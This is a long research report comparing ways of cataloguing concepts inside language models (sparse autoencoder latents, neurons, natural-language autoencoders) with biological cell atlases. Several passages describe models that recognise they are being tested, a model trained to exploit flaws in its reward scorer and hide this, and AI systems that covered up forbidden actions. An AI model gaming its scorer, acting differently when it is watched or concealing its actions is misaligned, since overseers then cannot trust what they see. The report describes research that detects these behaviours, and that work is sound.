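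Real language models fall well short of these conditions. Nobody knows the right dictionary size, or whether one exists, and the reconstructions contain errors. A standard guarantee that small errors cannot change the code very much requires

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest overlap (cosine similarity) between any two directions. One of the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 has 49,152 latents for activations of 768 numbers. With so many directions in so small a space, μ cannot be lower than about 0.036, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active latents. That SAE used 42 on average. Missing the guarantee does not prove that an equally good rival exists, but it means that a low error is no assurance of having found the only answer.

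The experiments do not fully support the claim that many dictionaries do equally well. In the GPT-2 SAEs, reconstruction error kept falling as the dictionary grew, so the larger dictionaries captured information that the smaller ones missed. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add that separate training runs can produce different latents, and they regard SAE features as underdetermined when researchers present them as mechanisms.

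A catalogue can still be useful without being unique. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary to suit the task, and laboratories could agree on one. Other researchers could reuse the lung atlas's 61 labels because everyone had the same 61, whether or not that number was uniquely right. But a concept's absence from an agreed catalogue does not prove that the network lacks it. A researcher who searched the nine-latent dictionary for "blue" and found no entry would be wrong to conclude that the network does not represent blue.

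### The days of the week on a circle

So far, this report has treated each concept as one direction with a strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes concepts that do not fit this form. When a group of related SAE latents in GPT-2 was used to reconstruct the model's activations for the names of weekdays, the resulting points formed a circle, with the days in order.

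If the days are evenly spaced, each is about 51 degrees from the next. A position on the circle takes two numbers, and neither is enough by itself. With Monday at the far right, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate and differ only in the vertical one. The circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic, since adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees, which takes Saturday to Monday. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use it this way. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two larger language models, changing the position on the circle changed the answers to calendar arithmetic questions.

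A catalogue could describe this circle with seven latents, one per day, with one active at a time. It could also use four latents, for right, left, up and down, with at most two active at a time. Either set can rebuild all seven points, but a list of seven separate names omits that Sunday is next to Monday, which the arithmetic depends on. Engels and colleagues would instead treat the circle as one two-dimensional feature.

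*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar shape in how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks. The number of characters so far in the line is represented along a curve in the model's activations, and a family of latents covers that curve, each responding to one stretch. The latents and the curve are both accurate descriptions, much as biologists can describe the excitatory neurons of the cortex either as a series of types or as a gradient. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that the subspaces SAE features occupy can be reproducible even when the individual features are not. If so, some entries in a shared catalogue should be subspaces rather than single directions.

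### Independent measurements for models

An SAE's latents and the passages used to label them come from the same activations, so a clear label is weaker evidence for a latent than a matching shape is for a type of neuron. To test a latent, researchers need measurements that weren't used to train the SAE.

The effect of an intervention on the model's behaviour is the most obvious candidate, and removing Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent is a small example. Hu and colleagues stress that a model can contain information without using it, and interventions help to test whether the information is used. They also warn that an effect does not reveal what a component does, partly because later parts of the model can compensate for a missing one.

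Some interventions cannot distinguish between the dictionaries. Adding "blue square" to an activation is the same change as adding "blue" and "square", so the model will behave identically. A more telling experiment would remove "blue" and leave "square" in place, an edit for which the nine-latent dictionary has no entry. If the model could still identify the shape but not the colour, that would favour the six-latent dictionary.

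A second check is to trace which earlier parts of a model drive a latent and which later parts respond to it, as neuroscientists trace a neuron's wiring. Researchers can also save copies of a model throughout training to see when each concept appears, which gives a more complete record than anyone has of human development. But training adjusts the whole network at once, and concepts do not arise by division, as cells do, so this history need not form a tree.

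Researchers could look for an equivalent of the retina result by grouping the same latents separately by the text that activates them, the effects of removing them and their connections, then checking whether the groups match. Judging by the cortex, broad groups are more likely to match than narrow ones.

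## The case for studying models without a catalogue

Since 2025, some of the teams that did most to develop SAEs have come to doubt that a list of concepts is worth building. A list takes a great deal of work to build, and much simpler methods worked better on several of the tasks they wanted it for. This objection is separate from the one that no list is uniquely correct, which a researcher can accept while still wanting everyone to agree on one.

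### Looking for harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on the team's attempt to use them. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to support ambitious safety work, SAEs should already help with some ordinary task people care about. They chose detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful.

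The detectors read the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and learned from 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a quoted dangerous request. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

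As a baseline, the team used a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and flags the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. The team measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher total than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those it had learned from and about 0.999 on the new ones.

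No single SAE latent could do the task, even on the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had expected a few clean concepts to carry over to new situations better than a weighted sum of everything, which might pick up accidents of the training data. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

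Part of the trouble was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. Better SAEs might fix that. But Smith and colleagues also considered that "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy category with no simple counterpart inside the model, in which case even a perfect catalogue would have no entry for it. That would be hard to square with how reliably a linear probe recognises harmful intent, and their results do not show whether it is true.

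A result for one concept in one model is weak evidence, but Kantamneni and Engels (2025) also found that SAE-based classifiers generally did worse than simple baselines in a broader comparison, which included cases with little data or many wrong labels. Anthropic researchers did find a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse when they used each latent's strongest response anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues point out that this method does not consistently beat a probe that can also draw on the whole prompt.

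### Judging methods by what they can do

By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had turned this experience into a general policy, set out in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team argues that researchers should start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on current models that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. In 2024 the team had measured its progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. It reduced the error but could not say what a lower error allowed anyone to do.

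The document's main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's to get a steering vector that roughly represented "this is a test". When they subtracted this vector while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, and SAEs did no better. The researchers needed a direction for only one concept, so they could make it from two prompts without knowing anything about the millions of other entries in a dictionary.

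Google DeepMind acknowledges that tasks can mislead too, since a lie detector that catches only open admissions could pass its test and still miss strategic deception. The team wants attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to be judged by the same practical standard, though it doesn't want everyone to stop making them.

Anthropic's team held on for longer to its main goal of understanding models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a move over the past year towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people who read only the written text may miss problems. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden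 actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Much of this argument rests on urgency, which does not show that a catalogue is impossible or useless. A team that needs results in 18 months could sensibly decline a project like the Human Cell Atlas, which took ten years to approach a first draft. The disappointment with SAEs is stronger evidence, since both teams had invested heavily in them and had good reason to want them to succeed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejects extracted lists for a different reason, arguing that a network's own neurons are readable as they are.

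### Turning an activation into text

Probes and steering vectors require a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. If they were the only alternatives, a catalogue would still be the obvious way to find the concepts nobody had thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that could find such concepts without a catalogue. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a short list of active latents.

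The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation, z, of up to about 500 tokens. The second, called the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average error:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h, and E is the average over many activations and explanations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes explanations more likely when they lead to smaller errors.

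Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor guessed the average every time.

An explanation can produce a low error without being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during the main training. To check that the two copies had not developed a private code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into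 French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Probably nobody would have built a probe in advance that could find this.

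The explanations also showed signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. They also appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. These rates are useful mainly for comparison, because the researchers counted a transcript if the explanation for any one of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, this method detected awareness less often than reading the model's written reasoning did, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response.

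The most direct comparison with SAEs was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had been trained on invented documents according to which such recipes score higher. An AI auditor won if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviours. With NLAs and no access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time. Without NLAs, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive.

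The comparison was not quite even. Both tools learned from general text that left out the invented documents, but the NLA, unlike the SAE, started as a copy of the target model, which had already learned from those documents. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained on a later one did not reveal the motive. Auditors who could search the original pretraining text found the documents easily, and NLAs did not help them, although an investigator of a real problem may have no such documents to find.

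### Plausible descriptions that are false

NLAs often invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. False claims were common and did not become noticeably rarer during training.

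A researcher can catch an invented chronicle by reading the text, but has no text to check when an explanation describes what the model suspects or intends. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain, and nobody can trace a sentence in its explanation back to a particular part of the activation. A latent's value, by contrast, comes from a simple calculation, which leaves less room for invention. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* therefore argues that NLAs fail both standards, because they neither explain the mechanism nor provide a monitor people can trust.

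That seems too harsh, because researchers can test some explanations by intervention. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that would naturally end in "rabbit". The team rewrote the explanation to describe a rhyme about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another case, the explanations suggested that the model had ignored a faulty calculator because it had already worked out the answer, and the researchers confirmed this using latents from an SAE dictionary.

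### What a list can still do

In 2025, Peng and colleagues argued that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. On this view, the negative results come from using SAEs to act on known concepts. A linear probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. Nanda makes the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, based on the DeepMind team's experience. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simple methods beat them when the team already knew what it wanted to find.

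In a small example from the harmful-intent study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe that then beat the SAEs. But Kantamneni and Engels found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. Researchers can now get unexpected hypotheses from NLAs too, so discovery alone is no longer a strong reason to build a catalogue.

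Comparing models is a better reason to build a catalogue. A shared dictionary like that of Ognev and colleagues can reveal differences that nobody suspected, because researchers can compare how often each latent is active in each model. NLA explanations have no fixed entries to count. Researchers can count mentions of a topic, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with languages, but they have to choose the topic first.

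The volume of text adds to the difficulty. At 500 tokens per explanation, an NLA would have to generate 20 trillion tokens to describe the 40 billion activations that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. Explaining a sample of them would be enough for common concepts but could easily miss rare ones. Software could group the sampled explanations by topic, name each group and count how many explanations from each model belong to it. The result would be another concept catalogue, made of clusters of sentences, and its makers would have to decide how finely to divide them.

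### Predicting how cells respond

Some biologists have also moved on from listing types. A drug developer who knows only that a tissue contains goblet cells cannot predict what will happen if a drug switches off one of those cells' genes. Laboratories can now alter genes in large numbers of cells and then sequence each cell, and researchers train deep-learning models on the results to predict the effects of untested changes.

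In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared such models with deliberately simple baselines and found that the baselines did just as well. One baseline predicted the effect of altering two genes by adding the effects of altering each one alone. If the first change raises the log activity of some third gene by 1 and the second raises it by 0.5, the prediction for both is 1.5. This sum ignores any interaction between the two genes, which a deep model might be expected to capture. As with linear probes, the comparison with a simple method showed how little the elaborate methods added, but here the elaborate methods were the alternative to a catalogue.

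Biologists who predict how cells respond to genetic changes can do without an agreed list of cell types, partly because they share a list of genes. They can name the gene they altered and the genes that responded, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment. Separately trained language models have no such shared list, since the 300th number in one model's activation has no particular relation to the 300th in another's. English descriptions could provide a common vocabulary if they became reliable enough. Until then, researchers still need some shared set of units to state a finding about one model's internals in terms they can test in another.

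## What the unit of a catalogue should be

Two biologists who disagree about a cell type can still point to the same cells, because a membrane separates each cell from its neighbours before anyone clusters it. Each cell in the lung atlas remained the same cell after the merging, so Sikkema and colleagues could count how many kept their original label. Activations and neurons also exist before anyone studies them, but the entries in most concept catalogues are SAE latents, which exist only once somebody has trained an SAE. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, has a number in only one dictionary.

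Researchers also use the word "feature" in several senses, so two laboratories could each report 10,000 features and have counted different things. Elhage and colleagues described an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would respond to one feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, so a feature there is a property of the input. Many later papers use the word for a latent. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature as any subspace of a layer's representation, such as a line or a plane, and treat its meaning as a separate question that needs its own evidence. Under that definition, the plane containing the weekday circle is a feature, but so is a direction chosen at random.

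### Cells as sums of gene programs

Biologists have had to choose between units too. A cluster has room for only one fact about a dividing goblet cell. Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, made the gene program the unit instead. They model each cell as a weighted sum:

x ≈ u₁g₁ + u₂g₂ + … + u_K g_K

Here x is the cell's list of gene activities. Each g is a program, a list with one weight per gene, and each u is a usage, the amount of the corresponding program in this cell. No weight or usage can be negative. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), estimates the programs and usages together from all the cells.

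Suppose, in an invented example with three genes, that the goblet-cell program is (8, 0, 2) and the division program is (0, 6, 4). A cell that uses 0.7 of the first and 0.3 of the second has the profile (5.6, 1.8, 2.6). The third gene belongs to both programs, and its activity is the sum of their contributions, so it doesn't have to be assigned to just one.

Kotliar and colleagues call a program like the goblet cell's an identity program, because only cells of one type use it. Cell division is an activity program, which cells of many types can use. The algorithm does not separate the two kinds, so the researchers classify each program afterwards by checking whether it appears alongside many unrelated programs or only within one cell type and its close relatives.

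NMF starts from random numbers, so different runs on the same data can give different results. When Kotliar and colleagues ran it 200 times on the same simulated cells, some runs split a true program into two and others merged two into one. Their remedy, consensus NMF, repeats the factorisation many times, discards programs that have few close matches in other runs, clusters the rest and takes the median of each cluster. It then recalculates every cell's usages with those programs fixed. The analyst still has to choose K, usually by looking for a value that gives stable programs and a low error. *Epigenetic modulation of stromal cell states underpins pathological tissue niches*, a recent study of Crohn's disease, compared values from 4 to 25 in this way and chose 17.

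The simulation had 15,000 cells of 13 types, with one activity program running in some cells of four types. Consensus NMF recovered 61% of the activity program's genes when 5% of the genes it selected were wrong. Clustering recovered 56%, which was the best it could be expected to do, because Kotliar and colleagues had used the true answers to place cells in clusters.

They then reanalysed 52,600 cells from brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Of the 31 programs they found, 28 were identity programs, two were phases of cell division, and one was a response to lack of oxygen. About 11% of the cells, of many types, used the oxygen program. The original study had looked for oxygen shortage by staining for a single gene and had detected little. It had also named one cluster "proliferative precursors", but that cluster contained dividing cells of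 several types, including immature muscle. The clustering had grouped these cells because they were all dividing, and so had presented a shared activity as a cell type.

### Methods that assume one label per cell

An SAE rebuilds an activation in nearly the same way. A latent's direction corresponds to a program and its strength to that program's usage, so a latent resembles a gene program more than a cell type.

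This matters for anyone borrowing tools from cell atlases, because many of those tools assume that each item has exactly one label. The entropy measure from the lung atlas is an example. Suppose two teams agree that a set of sentences is about both the Golden Gate Bridge and travel plans, but each team can record only one label per sentence. If one team always records the bridge and the other always records travel, the entropy is 0.69, which is above the lung atlas's threshold for serious disagreement, even though the teams agree on what every sentence is about. A better measure for latents would compare, one latent at a time, the sentences on which each team finds it active.

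The search for marker genes has a similar weakness. It compares the cells inside a cluster with those outside, and in the simulation this led clustering to include genes for a division-like activity among the markers of a cell type. If most passages that activate a bridge latent come from travel writing, the same comparison will make hotels look like part of the latent's meaning. A regression that includes the other active latents could separate the bridge from travel if some passages mention the bridge without any travel.

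Proportions also mean something different for latents. The shares of the cell types in a blood sample add up to 100%, so one type's share can rise just because another type has become rarer, but the frequencies of latents have no fixed total. Biologists normally treat a row that mixes two cell types as an error and remove it, whereas nearly every activation is a mixture. Kotliar and colleagues' model handles mixtures better than clustering does. It represented two cells caught in one droplet as a sum of two identity programs, and it still recovered the programs when half the simulated rows were such pairs.

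The consensus procedure is probably the most useful thing to borrow. Researchers could train many SAEs from different random starts and catalogue only the latents that recur. They could also copy the test for activity programs by recording whether a latent appears with many unrelated latents, as one for questions might, or only in one narrow context. Identity programs have no obvious counterpart. Most organoid cells used just one program heavily, their identity, but a piece of text has a language, a subject and a tone at once, and none of these defines the text the way its type defines a cell.

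SAE latents also differ from NMF programs in that their directions can contain negative numbers, so one latent can lower what another raises. Cells do the same whenever one program represses another's genes, but NMF cannot represent this.

Both methods assume that the parts add up. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that this assumption can fail in a language model. Hewitt trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. In a second experiment, two directions each produced their own task, but their sum produced an unrelated third. Hewitt optimised these directions to behave this way, so the results show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is typical of latents. They are still a reason for a catalogue to state the range of strengths over which its makers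 tested each name.

### The return to neurons

A neuron avoids some of these problems because the model's own designers fixed the list. In a language model, the neurons are in the MLP blocks, one of the two main parts of each layer. Each neuron reads the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer, and computes one number. It then adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by that one, back into the stream. The output of a block with N neurons is therefore

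m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N

where a is a neuron's activation and w is its fixed output direction. This is the same kind of sum as before, except that the model itself computes it, and no second network has to estimate the parts.

| Unit | Exists before the analysis? | How many apply to one item |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type | The cells do, the grouping may not | One |
| Gene program | The genes do, the fitted weights do not | Usually one to a few |
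| SAE latent | Disputed | Typically tens |
| Neuron | Yes | Nearly all, most of them weakly |

Researchers had mostly given up on neurons by 2023. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, recounts that Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in their small model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata estimated that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative.

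Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle to "recursive generalization". During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic, but its responses have a traceable connection. Cammarata also withdraws a well-known piece of evidence for superposition, a circuit in an image model that seemed to store a car concept among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata helped discover that circuit in 2019 and now says no later neuron reads the combination back out.

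These percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a label such as "do it yourself, and words ending in -iy" could count as one thing or two.

A stricter comparison came from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked how many units are needed to reproduce one piece of behaviour, choosing the right verb after phrases such as "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars". They scored every unit in Llama 3.1 8B for its effect on the choice, kept the highest-scoring ones as a circuit, and set the rest to their average values. Faithfulness is then

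F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, measured with only the circuit C intact, with the whole model M intact, or with nothing intact (∅). If the whole model prefers "are" to "is" by 4 points, the circuit by 3.8 and the fully averaged model by 0, F is 0.95. They also checked the reverse, that averaging out the circuit alone destroys the preference.

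A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both checks, making it about as compact as the circuits made of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues attribute the much worse results for neurons in earlier studies to the use of the MLP block's outputs, after the sum above has mixed the neurons together. Using each neuron's own activation made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and an improved scoring method closed the rest of the gap. Verb agreement is a simple task with templated sentences, but the team also traced how the model gets from a city to its state's capital and found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps.

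*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) suggests a compromise in which features are groups of neurons, found by applying a relative of non-negative matrix factorization to neuron activations. The features for the different weekdays share a core set of neurons, and each day also has neurons of its own. On this account, neurons are like genes and the groups are like gene programs, so a catalogue of single neurons would resemble an annotated list of genes more than a cell atlas.

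### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire published its technical evidence on 10 November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks, called experts. On each token, the team kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token would fall by about 6%. The weaker activations therefore contribute to the model's predictions, but only a little given how many there are.

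Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier units drive a neuron and which later units use it, and grouped its strong activations into modes by these connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested the descriptions in several ways:

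| Test | What the description was used for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Telling passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Predicting strong activations token by token and putting the predictions in place of the neuron | 73% of the recoverable damage undone |
| Input synthesis | Writing new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

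The detection score is the least impressive because text that activates a neuron is easy to tell apart from random text. A description of just "sport" would do well for a neuron that responds to tennis scores. Simulation is a harder test. If switching off the neuron does damage, a neuron simulated from a good enough description should repair it. The 73% is a share of the most the team thought any simulation could restore, and it applies only to strong activations.

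Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They read the output with the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts are present partway through a model (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

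One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It helps the model answer "John" both when a question is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same name both times. An existing automated label, based on the inputs, did not mention this. Their 1% therefore does not directly contradict the older findings, which concerned inputs. It also does not settle how many neurons contribute different things on different occasions.

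In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, without requiring any training.

Catalogues of neurons already exist. Goodfire has published a neuron atlas to accompany its paper. The *Neuron Persona Library* has an entry for each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B. Its makers pushed each neuron up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model described itself as something other than an AI. It said it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up. One prompt is a narrow basis for a label, and no person has checked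 the labels. But anyone with a copy of the model can look up layer 7, neuron 271, whereas looking up an SAE latent also requires the same dictionary.

### Larger models and stranger text

The 92.2% figure from Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reports a test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss.

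The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest model of Google's Gemma 3 family to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. The share also fell and the number rose in the other three families of ordinary, or dense, models, though in one of them the number rose only 1.4-fold.

This is compatible with the finding that single neurons are readable, since each of those 286,000 could have a clear description. But the large number makes it harder to explain what a model is doing on a given token by listing its active neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because they were explaining one choice between two verbs, while the loss depends on everything the model predicts. SAEs use far fewer latents per layer, but their reconstructions also raise the loss, so a fair comparison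 would also need the rise in loss to be the same for neurons and latents.

The test also makes the Goodfire figure look less exceptional. Tigges and colleagues had left a shared expert that processes every token untouched. Counting that expert's neurons, they kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, while inneratom-ai needed 12% after ranking all of them together. The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent clarity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sent similar tokens to the same expert. The group has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used.

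Another objection is that descriptions are tested on ordinary documents. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that descriptions that work on such text prove little, because researchers want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has foreseen. The post proposes testing them on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The objection applies equally to SAE latents, whose labels also come from whatever text the researchers happened to use.

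Some researchers still regard neurons as the wrong unit. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context, and use dictionary learning to separate the features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave better explanations than neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Cammarata could attribute this result to AlexNet's old design. In Cammarata's experiments with another early image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture made nearly all the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

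The two camps may partly be describing different places in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where every layer's results share limited space, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, neurons could be good catalogue entries for what the MLP blocks compute. The residual stream would still need latents or something like them, because it has no neurons.

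### An experiment to decide between neurons and latents

None of the existing tests settles the matter. A description that predicts when a unit is active shows only an association, which Joshi and colleagues stress does not reveal what the unit does. Arora and colleagues intervened on neurons and latents and compared the two directly, but they counted units without testing whether a person could have predicted the effects of the interventions from the labels.

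A decisive experiment would combine these. Researchers would compare neurons and latents from the same MLP blocks in several sizes of one model, perhaps Gemma 3, for which SAEs are already available. One language model would describe both from the same text. A second, given only those descriptions, would predict how removing particular units would change the model's answers. The researchers would then remove those units and score the predictions, allowing the same number of neurons as latents. They would have to choose the behaviours beforehand and include the unusual kinds of text that testingthewaters lists. Because neurons leave nothing out, whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct would count against it.

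The experiment would also need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many standard methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers should therefore run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model and on random directions in the trained one. A unit doesn't belong in a catalogue if its description predicts no better than the descriptions from these controls.

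If neurons matched latents at every size, there would be little reason to train dictionaries for MLP blocks. If latents outperformed neurons by more as the models grew, the rising neuron counts would be the likely explanation, and it would make sense to try groups of neurons next. If neurons performed better, the makers of a shared catalogue would still have to match neurons between models, a step that a joint dictionary makes unnecessary.

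## How finely to divide cells and concepts

A model's designers fix the number of its neurons, but the number of cell types or SAE latents depends heavily on a setting that researchers choose when they look for them. For cells, this is the resolution of the clustering algorithm, and for latents it is the dictionary size. The lung atlas has 61 cell types, while researchers have trained SAEs with anywhere from 512 to about 34 million latents. Biologists have struggled with their setting for longer and have developed several ways to check it.

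### When two clusters merge

Louvain clustering looks for a division of the neighbour graph with high modularity. This score rises when more links fall inside the communities than chance would put there. With an adjustable resolution γ, it is

Q = Σ [L/m − γ(K/2m)²]

The sum runs over the communities. L is the number of links inside a community, m is the number of links in the whole graph, and K is the community's total degree, the sum of the number of links attached to each of its cells. L/m is the share of all links inside the community, and (K/2m)² is roughly the share expected there if the same links joined cells at random. A larger γ gives more weight to the expected share, which favours smaller communities.

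Consider two communities with total degrees K₁ and K₂ and e links between them. If the algorithm merges them, those e links become internal and add e/m to the score. The expected share grows too, from (K₁² + K₂²)/4m² to (K₁ + K₂)²/4m², an increase of K₁K₂/2m². The change in the score is

ΔQ = e/m − γK₁K₂/(2m²)

so merging raises the score when

e > γK₁K₂/(2m)

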